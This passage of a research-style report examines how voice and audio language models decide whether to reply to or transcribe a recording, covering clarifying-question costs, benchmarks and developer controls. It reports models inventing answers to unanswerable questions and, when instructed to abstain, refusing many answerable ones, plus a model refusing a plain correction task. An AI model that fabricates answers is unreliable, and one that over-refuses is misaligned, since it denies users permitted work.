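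But these users chose whether to speak or type, and people probably choose voice more often when they want to chat. The gap could come from who uses voice and what they use it for. A comparison of the two voice modes ChatGPT had at the time supports this. The classifiers found cues slightly more often in the older mode, which transcribed the user's speech and passed it to a text model, than in the newer mode, where the model processed the audio directly.

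A randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT gives stronger evidence. It assigned participants to text, a voice mode with an engaging personality or one with a neutral personality, and 981 people completed the 28 days. The pattern from ordinary use disappeared when people couldn't choose between voice and text. Classifiers found emotional cues in the assistant's messages more often in text than in either voice mode. The engaging voice showed more of these cues than the neutral one, but its users didn't respond with more of their own.

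The trial isn't a pure comparison of speaking and typing. System prompts gave the voice modes their personalities, while text users had the ordinary ChatGPT, and participants in the voice groups could also type. The trial still shows that voice alone doesn't produce conversations with more emotional cues.

Even in ordinary use, the average is a poor guide to any one person. Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. For most classifiers, most of these users rarely or never triggered the classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. As an invented example, suppose a cue for wanting comfort appears in 2% of text conversations and 10% of voice conversations. The cue is five times as common in voice, but an assistant that treated every speaker as looking for comfort would be responding to a cue that is absent from 90% of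 voice conversations.

A speaker's voice could provide better evidence, if the model can hear it. Jin and colleagues found that a common training method prevents this by training a model to respond to speech as a language model would respond to the transcript, so the model learns nothing that the transcript leaves out. Their system named the speaker's emotion correctly only 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions. Training on labelled emotions and genders, together with ordinary speech tasks, raised this to 90%, but accuracy on one of two tests of spoken questions fell by 16 points. Even if a model correctly recognises sadness, it can't infer from that alone whether the speaker wants comfort or a solution.

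### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that can't infer what the user wants can ask, but questions take time and can be irritating. The choice comes down to comparing two costs. If p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, it should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

Suppose a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 2. At 70% confidence, guessing has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant should ask. At 85%, the expected penalty is 1.5, so it should act on its guess. The two penalties are equal at 80% confidence, or 1 − 2/10.

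This version assumes that the user's reply removes all doubt. If it only raises the probability of success from p to q, the assistant should ask when

(q − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

With the same penalties, a question must raise the probability by more than 20 percentage points to be worth asking. Raising it from 70% to 95% is enough (a benefit of 2.5 against a penalty of 2), but raising it from 70% to 85% is not (1.5 against 2). A vague question such as "What would you like me to do?" may also take the user more effort to answer than "Shall I write that down or answer it?"

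The same comparison applies to reasoning at length, with the burden of the delay replacing the burden of the question. In VERA, LiveAnswer took about eight seconds longer to respond than GPT-realtime. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, LiveAnswer's extra accuracy is worth 5.3 on a mathematics problem and 0.36 on a factual question. A user who counts the eight-second delay as a loss of 1 should want LiveAnswer for mathematics and GPT-realtime for facts.

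Reasoning helps when the input contains the answer and the model has to work it out. But if a recorded question could equally be dictation or a request, the model can find out which only by asking the user or checking the product's settings.

The consequences of guessing wrong or asking also vary by product. If a dictation app answers a question instead of transcribing it, the user can delete the answer and try again. But if an assistant mistakes a remark for an instruction to send a message, the user can't take the message back. Asking is more of a burden in speech than on a screen, because the user has to listen to the whole question and answer it aloud.

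To apply the rule, an assistant needs a realistic value for p, and DuplexJev's probabilities are one candidate. On 100 spoken questions with four options each, the system got 90 right. When it answered only if its probability was at least 95%, it answered 87 questions with 93% accuracy, or about 81 right and 6 wrong. About nine of the 13 answers it withheld, or roughly 70%, would have been right. With penalties of 10 and 2, withholding them was better on average, provided that the user could have settled those questions. Thirteen questions are too few to rely on, and they tested knowledge rather than what a user wanted.

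### Asking about ambiguous spoken questions

*Data-Centric Improvements for Enhancing Multi-Modal Understanding in Spoken Conversation Modeling* (Chen, Sun and Arık, 2025) introduces ASK-QA, a test of whether models ask for clarification in spoken conversation. Each recording contains a story and a conversation about it, all in synthetic voices, and ends with a question that may be ambiguous. In one example, a driver is caught in a runaway car, and the user asks, "Who helped?" Several people tried, so the model might ask, "Do you mean who initially tried to help?" The user says they mean the person who succeeded, and the model can then name the highway patrol officer.

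The test runs as a dialogue:

1. The model responds to the recording.
2. A language model judges whether the response is an answer or a clarifying question.
3. If it is a question, another language model, which knows what the user meant, replies as the user. A synthetic voice adds both turns to the recording, and the model tries again.
4. After an answer, or after three clarifying questions, the program scores how close the final response is in meaning to the correct one.

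After standard fine-tuning on all the training data, Gemini Pro scored 78.85 out of 100 and a smaller open model scored 68.80. Adding exercises in transcribing the story, transcribing the conversation and picking the right response from a list raised the scores to 80.12 and 71.09. When the open model was trained on a tenth of the data, leaving out either transcription exercise lowered its score by more than three points, and leaving out the choice of response lowered it by about half as much. The score therefore depends a good deal on how well the model recognizes the speech in the recording, as well as on whether it asks at the right time.

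ASK-QA also has no penalty for questions, so a model that asks three before answering can get the same score as one that answers correctly at once. With a penalty of 2 each, those questions would add up to more than half the penalty for a wrong answer. Subtracting a fixed amount for each question would make the test match the rule and show whether a model asks too often.

The ambiguity in ASK-QA concerns what the user's question refers to. The user always wants an answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would ask "Do you want a reply or a transcript?"

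### Telling a model to admit that it doesn't know

A developer can try to make a model more cautious with a line in the prompt. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tested this by pairing recordings with written questions, some of which the recordings didn't answer. They told the model to use only information from the audio and to reply with a fixed sentence if the answer wasn't there.

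They compared Qwen2-Audio with a two-part system in which Whisper transcribes the recording and the text model Qwen2.5 answers from the transcript. One test set has 100 questions about synthetic speech, and the other has 376 questions about passages read by people. Each table cell gives the rate without the instruction, then the rate with it.

| System and recordings | Invented an answer to an unanswerable question | Refused an answerable question |
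|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, synthetic speech | 92.5% → 17.5% | 6.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, human speech | 94.0% → 69.8% | 0.0% → 0.7% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5, synthetic speech | 62.5% → 2.5% | 0.0% → 6.7% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5, human speech | 87.2% → 67.7% | 0.7% → 11.3% |

On the synthetic set, the instruction stopped most of Qwen2-Audio's fabrications, but the model then refused 37 of the 60 questions it should have answered, up from four. The refusals did less harm than that increase suggests. Correct answers fell from 18 to nine, so about three quarters of the additional refusals replaced answers that weren't right anyway. Part of the reason may be that Qwen2-Audio processes only the first 30 seconds of a recording, and all of these recordings were longer.

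On human speech, the instruction had much less effect on both invented answers and mistaken refusals. Qwen2-Audio still invented answers to 164 of the 235 unanswerable questions, but it refused only one of the 141 answerable ones.

To find out why the two sets gave different results, the researchers asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. Qwen2-Audio invented answers at similar rates for both, 78.6% for synthetic speech and 72.2% for human speech, so the difference between the sets must come mainly from the questions. A language model had written the unanswerable questions in the synthetic set, while people had written those in the other set to look answerable. Qwen2-Audio could apparently abstain when a question plainly didn't fit the recording, but not when the recording contained something that resembled an answer.

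The two-part system invented answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions when they were asked in synthetic speech and 65.9% of the same questions in human speech, where Whisper made more mistakes. Tests that use only synthetic speech, as VERA and ASK-QA do, may therefore overstate how well such systems would work with real users.

These results also matter for estimating p in the rule for asking. A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten of Qwen2-Audio's samples received the same verdict, usually because the model invented an answer every time. A measure of disagreement among the samples scored 0.506 at predicting which questions the model would wrongly answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

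The model's internal state was more informative. Nesterenko and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it scored 0.773. The predictor worked best at layer 16 of 32, which is also the end of the range where Baroudi and colleagues' task directions worked in the same model. The score is uncertain because it is the best of 16 variants and the model usually got all but 25 of the 235 questions wrong. If the result holds, an assistant could use such a predictor to decide whether to ask, even when its answers sound confident.

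The study measures whether a model can detect that an answer is missing. Detecting that the user's purpose is missing is a different ability and may be harder, because the recording may show no sign of a problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to infer

Developers also publish general guidance on how far a model should go in guessing what people want. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked models to notice which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This guidance is close to the rule for asking, but it doesn't include numbers.

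OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it writes that models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

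The same context can mislead or embarrass. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a pregnancy in one conversation, then in another asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. The pregnancy may help ChatGPT understand the request, but ChatGPT should leave it out of the message.

The Spec also ranks whose intentions a model should follow. Developers can direct the model in their applications within limits set by OpenAI, and users can direct it within limits set by the developer. In a dictation app, this order favours transcribing a spoken question over answering it, because the developer has set the task.

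In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to people's unstated goals and standards. Responding to "What is this sound?" with a transcript would be too literal for a general assistant, while answering the question would be too liberal for a dictation app. OpenAI's announcement puts more weight than the constitution does on not being too literal.

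Such guidance describes what a company wants, which can differ from what its models do. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). The change may also be smaller than it sounds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For mode selection, the difficult cases are those near the break-even point, where guessing and asking work about equally well.

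## How can the choice of mode be tested?

A test of whether a model chooses the mode its developer wants must leave that choice to the model. Most benchmarks instead state the task and score how well the model performs it. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for audio-language models, is typical. For transcription, its typed prompt includes "Respond with only the transcript text and nothing else." Even when the recording is a spoken request, it adds "Listen to the audio and reply." Using the same prompts for every model makes the scores comparable, but a model that would have replied to the speaker without the transcription instruction can get the same score as one that would have transcribed the recording.

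Some prompts instruct the model not to make a particular mode error. *AU-Harness* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio models, includes the instruction "Do not transcribe or repeat the question" in one prompt for spoken reasoning questions.

Scoring can also hide mode errors. *SonicBench* (2026) tests how well models perceive physical properties of sound and instructs them to answer "A" or "B". When a model adds conversational filler, a program extracts the letter and scores only that. This is fair to a model that judged the sound correctly, but the results don't show that it added filler.

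### What 253 benchmarks cover

Benchmarks also cover some kinds of task much better than others. Ye and colleagues compared their Copilot sessions with the tasks in 253 benchmark papers on multimodal models. GPT-5.4 extracted 1,173 tasks from the papers. Two models labelled the capabilities each task needed, a third settled disagreements, and people checked the labels. The researchers kept the 866 tasks that used still images and weren't too broad to classify, then calculated a ratio for each pair of capabilities:

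supply-to-demand ratio = share of benchmark tasks / share of user sessions

A ratio of 1 means that the pair is as common in benchmarks as in use. These are seven of the ten most frequent pairs:

| Capabilities | Share of sessions | Benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Recognition and writing | 5.4% | 89 | 1.91 |
| Reading text and writing | 2.1% | 8 | 0.43 |
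| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Writing code and reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |
| Writing code and recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |

Benchmark tasks tend to end in a label, a value, a caption or a short explanation, but users often want a whole document or a working program. Someone who uploads a sketch of a web page may want the code for it. A model that described the sketch instead would lose very little of its score on these benchmarks, because few of their tasks require code.

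The comparison concerns capabilities, not modes, and Ye and colleagues don't count the benchmarks that leave the task unstated. The sessions also date from 2024, while the catalogue of benchmarks was current in May 2026.

### Separating the instruction from the sound

A wrong answer about a recording can mean that the model misheard the recording or misunderstood the instruction. Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, tried to separate the two. They took questions about speech and added a requirement unrelated to the sound, such as answering in capital letters or in JSON format. In other items, they asked for a piece of writing with a set length or keyword, or for step-by-step reasoning. A program checked most of the requirements, and GPT-4o judged the reasoning.

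To measure what speech training had made a model forget, they gave the same instructions to the text model it was built on, with a written description of each recording in place of the sound. The forgetting rate is the relative difference:

forgetting rate = (rate for the audio model − rate for its text model) / rate for its text model

| Audio-language model | Met the requirement | Its text model | Forgetting rate |
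|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 89.2% | 92.5% | −3.6% |
| DiVA | 76.1% | 92.5% | −17.7% |
| BLSP-Emo | 60.2% | 73.3% | −17.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 47.1% | – | – |
| SALMONN | 36.9% | 74.1% | −50.2% |
| LTU-AS | 29.2% | 64.7% | −54.9% |

Qwen2-Audio can't be compared with its underlying text model because that model had no instruction tuning to lose. DeSTA2 performed clearly best. Some of the researchers behind the test also worked on DeSTA2, but its lead is plausible because it was trained on answers generated by its own language model.

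To isolate instruction following, the test does not measure whether the model did the task. If a model is told to name the speaker's emotion in capitals but returns the speaker's words in capitals, it has made a mode error, yet its response would be scored as a success.

Lu and colleagues also scored how well models did the tasks, with and without the extra requirement. The requirement reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on emotion from 67.5% to 39.5%, although the recordings and the question were the same. For transcription, GPT-4o extracted the part of the response that best matched a transcript before it was scored, removing greetings and explanations. A correct transcript followed by an unwanted reply could therefore get a perfect score.

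A side experiment with SALMONN shows why a test needs to record what a model does when it fails the task. Scaling down, at the time of use, the matrices that LoRA had added to SALMONN's language model reduced the influence of its audio training. At one setting, the share of added requirements it met rose from 37% to 68%, but its accuracy at identifying the speaker's gender, without any added requirement, fell from 72.5% to 1.5%. Guessing would get about half right, so SALMONN must usually have produced something other than a gender. It may have refused, described the voice or replied to the speaker, and the score doesn't distinguish these.

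*IFEval-Audio* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores both the form and the content of each response. Its 280 items each pair a recording with a typed instruction and a reference answer. The instructions fall into six dimensions: required content, capitalisation, symbols, list structure, length and output format. The recordings are speech in 240 items and music or everyday sounds in the rest. The table gives totals over all items, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores for each dimension.

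| Model | Form right | Content right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 68% | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Whisper with a text model | 59% | 55% | 41% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 53% | 53% | 34% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 30% | 53% | 19% |

Requiring both the form and the content to be correct would catch a transcript given in place of an emotion. But it wouldn't show that the model had chosen the wrong mode, because a misheard word also makes the content wrong. Some failures of form have even less to do with the task. Qwen2-Audio met only 22% of the format requirements, partly because its JSON lacked the standard double quotation marks.

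Newer tests have better controls but still specify the task. *SEA-HELM Audio* (2026) uses a synthetic voice to read written prompts aloud, then compares a language model's answers to the transcribed speech with its answers to the original text. The language model and the scoring stay the same, so the difference shows how much performance drops when the prompt is spoken. But the whole recording is always a command, so the model never has to decide whether to treat it as content. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) tests instruction following with images in Chinese and English, using rules that a program can check.

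### Changing only the wording

Guo and colleagues tested how much SALMONN's results depend on how an instruction is phrased. They wrote a general instruction for each of seven tasks, then changed its punctuation, put it in capitals, or had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite it at three levels of length and complexity. For classification tasks, they also tried listing the permitted answers. Decoding had no randomness, so any difference came from the wording.

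Putting the transcription instruction in capitals raised SALMONN's word error rate from 2.1% to 12%. The model repeated itself more or wrote strings of capitalised speech sounds instead of words. Adding "Male or Female" to the question about gender made it answer "Male" almost every time. Longer and more complex instructions usually lowered the scores, though translation and speaker comparison were less sensitive.

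These effects are large, but they aren't clearly mode errors. A model that writes speech sounds is still transcribing, and one that always answers "Male" is still naming a gender, as the task requires. A test of mode selection therefore can't treat every drop in accuracy as a change of mode.

SALMONN is also an old model. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that rewording a question shifted older models' scores by up to about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attributed this to narrow instruction tuning that newer models have outgrown. But a newer model's average accuracy can stay steady even when rewording changes its answers. In *VocalGrad* (2026), recent models' accuracy stayed near chance when questions such as whether a voice gets louder or softer were reworded, but the rewording strongly changed how often Kimi-Audio gave each answer.

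*ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of experiment to nine audio-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-audio. It varies the wording, the required format and the number of tasks in one instruction. Its scoring comes close to detecting mode errors in transcription. It uses thresholds of 100% WER and three inserted words to flag responses that look like chat or an answer to a question, then scores each flagged response as if it were empty. A long reply therefore counts as 100% WER rather than, say, 233%, so a few such replies can't dominate the average.

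The thresholds are rough. If someone says "What model are you?" and the model replies "I'm Google Gemini", the response has three wrong words and no insertions, so its WER is exactly 100%, the same as an empty response or a badly misheard sentence of the same length. Li and colleagues also combine these flags with ordinary formatting failures in a single rate, so the results don't show how often a model gave a conversational response. They report, however, that GPT-4o-audio often added commentary to its answers.

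*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard for text models, in which a model passes an item only if it succeeds on all ten versions of a prompt, some reworded and some with slightly different requirements. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only about 78% of the ten-version items. Tests of mode selection could use the same standard, since a user who gets a transcript for one phrasing and a reply for the next can't rely on either.

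### Scoring which task the model did

A few tests record the task a model carried out, though all of them use text or state part of the task. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) told text models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a passage that itself contained a question or an exercise. The intended mode was always to work on the passage. A language model judged the output by answering yes-or-no questions about it. When the task was to translate a multiple-choice exercise into French, for example, it checked whether the output was in French and still had all the options.

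Llama 3.1 70B correctly translated 92% of the mathematics problems. When the material was a long passage followed by a question, it scored 9% on translation and 0% on the other three tasks. As a further check, the researchers compared the lengths of these outputs with those of the passages, because an answer is much shorter than a rewritten passage. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test is also limited because answering the question was never correct, so a model that always ignored embedded questions would get full marks.

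*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides a better model for controlling the cues. Its benchmark, SEAM, has 300 requests to edit a pasted text, each followed by a casual remark, such as "I barely slept last night", that the user doesn't want in the edited text. Each request comes in six versions, including one without the remark, one with a blank line before the remark, one with markers around the pasted text, and one with a remark that suits the material, such as a code comment after code.

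When only a line break preceded the remark, all 20 models sometimes included it, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 included it 19.0% of the time, rising to 56.0% when the remark suited the material. The rest of the request was identical, so this difference must come from the remark, although its meaning changed along with its style. SEAM measures where a model places the end of the content, and the task is always editing, so it covers only part of mode selection.

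*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) paired 653 vague questions about images, taken from Korean forums, with explicit versions. In one, the question "How do I remove this?" accompanies a photograph of a ceiling fitting. Making the questions explicit raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and the smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Clearer intent explains only part of the gain, because the explicit versions also name objects in the picture and, in one case, the video game it came from. A model that couldn't recognise the game would benefit from the name even if it had already understood the request.

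### A direct test

No published test appears to combine these parts into a measurement of mode selection. The following design is a construction from them, for recordings that might call for a reply or a transcript:

1. Collect recordings and label each with the wanted mode, preferably by asking the person who made it.
2. Make matched versions that keep the content fixed and change one cue.
3. Run each version several times without stating the task, and label the mode of every response before judging its quality.
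4. Count how often each wanted mode led to each chosen mode.

| Cue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Nothing typed | "Recorded on my phone" |
| Sentence type | "Is the meeting on Tuesday?" | "The meeting is on Tuesday." |
| Position of the command | Before the material | After the material |
| Product context | System prompt for a general assistant | System prompt for a dictation app |

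The typed note names no task, so it should not change the mode. If adding it makes the model stop replying to spoken questions, the model is choosing its mode by whether text is present. Changing the product context should often reverse the mode. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that always replies would pass every pair in which the mode should stay the same. ALME's Text Dominance Ratio can't replace this test because it measures which input a model relies on, not which task it performs.

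Matched versions also make small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model chooses the right mode for 80 of 100 recordings without the note and 70 with it. For two unrelated sets of recordings, a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. With matched recordings, we can look at only the recordings whose result changed. If 12 went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. Panthi and colleagues use this method, McNemar's test, to compare their versions.

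### Wanted and chosen modes

In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 audio clips from people who want a reply and 100 from people who want a transcript, and it responds to each with one or the other.

| Wanted mode | Model replied | Model transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Reply (100 chat clips) | 98 | 2 |
| Transcript (100 dictation clips) | 40 | 60 |

Averaged over the two modes, the model is right 79% of the time. If 95% of real traffic is chat, its accuracy weighted for traffic is

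0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

Both figures are correct, but the second makes it easy to miss a 40% failure rate in dictation. Out of 1,000 real inputs, the model would make 19 mode errors on 950 chat clips and 20 on 50 dictation clips, so dictation would account for more than half of the errors but only 5% of the inputs. A model that replied to every clip would score 95%, about one point less, even though it couldn't take dictation at all.

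The weighted figure also depends on the product. In an app where 95% of clips are dictation, the same model would be right 62% of the time. Publishing the whole table lets developers weight the results by their own traffic. The rates estimated from these counts are uncertain, since with 60 successes in 100 clips the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

A real table would need more columns, because some responses describe the recording, some ask what the user wants, and some transcribe it and then answer. Clarifying questions need their own column so that each can be given a penalty instead of being marked simply right or wrong. Word error rate should cover only responses that attempt a transcript, so that it doesn't mix misheard words with replies to the speaker.

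### When people disagree about the wanted mode

Some recordings have no single right label. If ten people hear a spoken question without any context, six might expect a reply and four a transcript. Benchmark designers usually remove such items. Choi and colleagues dropped every question that any of their seven annotators flagged as unsuitable or unclear, and kept 0.76% of the original 86,052. Strict filtering makes answers easier to score, but it would remove the hardest cases from a test of mode selection.

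A test can instead keep the votes and score each response by the share of people who wanted it. A reply to the disputed recording would score 0.6 and a transcript 0.4. No single response to that recording can score more than 0.6, so the maximum for the whole test is the average of each item's largest share. A model that scores 0.75 when the maximum is 0.78 could gain only 0.03 by guessing better.

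It might seem that a good model should match the votes by replying in 60% of runs. But if six in ten senders want a reply, always replying satisfies 60% of them, whereas a model that replies at random 60% of the time satisfies only

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

The votes can show where asking is worthwhile, but annotators report what they would want, which may differ from what the sender wanted. They may also disagree only because they lack information that the assistant would have, such as the name of the app. Giving annotators the same context the model gets would separate those cases from recordings that are ambiguous even with that context.

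### Limits of language-model judges

Thousands of responses are too many for people to label, so a language model would probably label most of them. This judge would have the same problem as the models it judges. If a response reads "What model are you?", the judge has to label it as a transcript instead of answering the question. The results from Hwang and colleagues suggest that older models, at least, can't be relied on to do this.

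If the judge hears the recording, its verdicts can also depend on how researchers package the audio. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested GPT-4o-audio as a judge of features such as pronunciation and speaking rate. Giving it worked examples as separate recordings hardly helped, but joining the recordings into one file improved its accuracy substantially. A text model with a correct transcript would usually be enough to label the mode, and it avoids this problem.

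Even a small error rate matters when mode errors are rare. If a judge mislabels 5% of responses in either direction, a true failure rate of 40% appears as 41%, but a true rate of 2% appears as

0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.8%

The measured rate is then more than three times the true one, and two good models could change places because of the judge.

Simple rules can do some of the scoring without a judge model. For example, a rule can classify a response as a transcript if it contains nearly all of the spoken words and little else. SEAM's scorer first looks for an exact phrase from the user's remark, then for its main words in any order, and only then uses a small language model to check for a paraphrase. Where a judge is necessary, it can be required to quote evidence. Choi and colleagues required their judge, GPT-5 Mini, to copy a line from the response to support each score, which lets a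 person check a verdict quickly.

People also need to check responses that the scorer passed. Panthi and colleagues read many of the outputs their scorer had flagged and found, for example, that two of the six errors flagged for Claude Opus 4.8 with markers were false alarms. They hadn't finished checking the outputs it had passed, so they report detected errors rather than a true error rate. A test of mode selection would need people to read a random sample of responses labelled as correct, with more from the rarer mode, where a few missed errors would change the result most.

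## How can developers and users control the choice of mode?

If a model replies to dictated clips when it should transcribe them, its developer can set the mode directly, using reserved tags or a model that has only one mode. This is reliable, but somebody has to know the right mode in advance. Instructions and further training instead help the model choose the mode itself. They also cover inputs nobody planned for, but the model can still choose the wrong mode.

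### Tags and templates

Audex, a model NVIDIA researchers presented in July 2026, reads and produces both text and sound. If a user types "Hello, how are you today?", such a model could either answer the greeting or read it aloud. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, resolve this ambiguity by placing a reserved text-to-speech tag at the start of the user's turn, which makes Audex read the greeting aloud. A different tag requests other sounds, such as birds in a forest.

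Tasks that turn sound into text have no tags. Transcription, translation and questions about a recording share one question-and-answer template, which pairs the recording with a written request. The tags therefore separate kinds of output, but the choice among these sound-to-text tasks still depends on how the model interprets the request.

A recording without a request doesn't fit this template. If Audex received one, its training would probably favour transcription. In the last stage of supervised training, about 61% of the examples that used the template had answers that began with a transcript, partly because the translation examples also include a transcript.

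The main results compare Audex with other models, not with an untagged version, so they don't show how much the tags contribute. *WavLLM* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for fixed signals. With varied wordings of the request for a transcript, the WER of SALMONN's 7-billion-parameter version rose from 2.4% to 81.8%, while that of the 13-billion-parameter version rose only from 2.1% to 3.5%. Newer models tolerate rewording better, but a tag avoids the problem because it has only one form.

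Mistral's speech model Voxtral has a tag for transcription. *Voxtral* (2025) argues that the task is unambiguous, so it doesn't need a typed prompt. But tags are less flexible than typed prompts. The developer needs a tag for every mode and has to know when to insert it, and a bare tag can't express a request such as "transcribe this, but leave out the small talk".

### Separate models for separate modes

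A developer can also train a model with only one mode. Mistral trained Voxtral Mini Transcribe only to transcribe recordings. It made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini Transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four groups of tests.

According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team went further and trained its speech recogniser not to follow natural-language instructions in the prompt, to guard against unwanted or misunderstood instructions. Qwen3-ASR uses the system prompt only as background knowledge, such as names that may come up. A dictation app built on it shouldn't need a rule against answering questions, but it also can't ask the model for a summary. Measuring how well this works on dictated questions would take a separate test.

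Qwen3-Omni's Captioner is fixed in a different mode. In an example from Qwen Cloud's *Audio understanding* documentation page, the Captioner receives a clip of hammering in which a man asks in Mandarin how he is supposed to work quietly. It describes the hammering, the echo in the room and the man's exasperation, and quotes his question as part of the scene, whereas a chat assistant might have sympathised or suggested earplugs.

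According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the developers made the Captioner by fine-tuning the general model on a large set of detailed audio descriptions. Training on captions made the failed versions of DeSTA2 ignore instructions, but a similar tendency is useful in the Captioner. Developers can't use a system message to change the format or focus of the description, which is always in English. Qwen recommends clips of no more than 30 seconds, since descriptions of longer ones may lose detail. For specific questions, such as whether the noise is a hammer or a drill, Qwen Cloud suggests using Qwen-Omni with a prompt instead.

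Alibaba's newer speech recogniser comes in five versions, which the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes. All of them transcribe speech, but they differ in what else they can do:

| Version | Intended use | Cleaned-up transcript | Speaker labels | Questions about the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filetrans | Audio files | No | No | No |
| Streaming | Live transcription | No | No | No |
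| Message | Voice input | Yes | No | No |
| Flash | Complete recordings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next | Transcription and analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Message version suits dictation because it removes filler words and applies the speaker's corrections as it transcribes. The app therefore doesn't need a second language model to tidy the text, a step where some dictation apps make mistakes.

Specialisation doesn't seem to bring much extra accuracy. On the easier part of LibriSpeech, Audex, which also chats, translates and generates music, has a word error rate of 1.34%, compared with 1.23% for the specialised Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR. But LibriSpeech is made from audiobooks, which rarely contain requests, so it barely tests the main reason to use a dedicated model, which is that it has less opportunity to reply to a request instead of transcribing it.

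Putting everything into one model can weaken some of its abilities. Audex scored 77.8% on IFBench, a test of following written instructions, while the text model it started from scored 82.9%. Most of Audex's other text scores changed by less than three points.

Using separate models for separate tasks doesn't remove the need to choose. A transcription model that receives the keyboard recording will return "What is this sound?" even if the user wanted an answer. In an app with several models, someone or something therefore still has to choose where to send each recording before any model receives it.

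### What instructions can and can't secure

A system prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, because it needs no training and the developer can change it in minutes. But the Gemini dictation report showed that even a detailed prompt with examples can fail on the inputs that matter most.

Models also fail with much simpler instructions. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a language model that was told to correct text from a speech recogniser. The text was "where is the nist hotel", and the model replied, "Sorry, i can't answer this question." *SpeechMapper* (2026) reports that even getting a language model to repeat a text between quotation marks can be difficult.

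A speech recogniser can fail in the opposite direction. In *Instruction-Following Speech Recognition* (2023), a model given the unfamiliar instruction "Annihilate Voice Interpretation System" transcribed the speech when it should have ignored it. These are isolated examples, but they suggest that when an instruction has little effect, a model falls back on the default behaviour it learned in training, which is answering for a chat model and transcribing for a recogniser. Starting with a model whose default suits the product is therefore safer than relying on a prompt to override the wrong one.

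Strengthening the prompt can create new errors. When Nesterenko and colleagues instructed Qwen2-Audio to indicate when a recording didn't contain the answer, it also refused many questions it should have answered. A strict rule against replying could make a general assistant fail to answer real requests, so developers need to test the rule on inputs that contain a request and inputs that don't.

A check on the output can catch some of the remaining errors. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* has the model verify that its answer is in the required format. But a model that misunderstood the task may also misjudge its own answer, so a dictation app could instead simply count how many words in the final text also appear in the raw transcript.

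| Final text | Words also in "where is the nist hotel" |
|---|---|
| "Where is the nearest hotel?" | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| "The nearest hotel is on Main Street." | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| "Sorry, I can't answer this question." | 0 of 6 (0%) |

If the share is below, say, 60%, the app can insert the raw transcript. This would let the correction through and block both replies. It would miss a reply that mostly repeats the question. It might also block a good correction of a badly misheard sentence, but in that case the user would get the raw transcript rather than an unwanted answer.

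### Routing the sound

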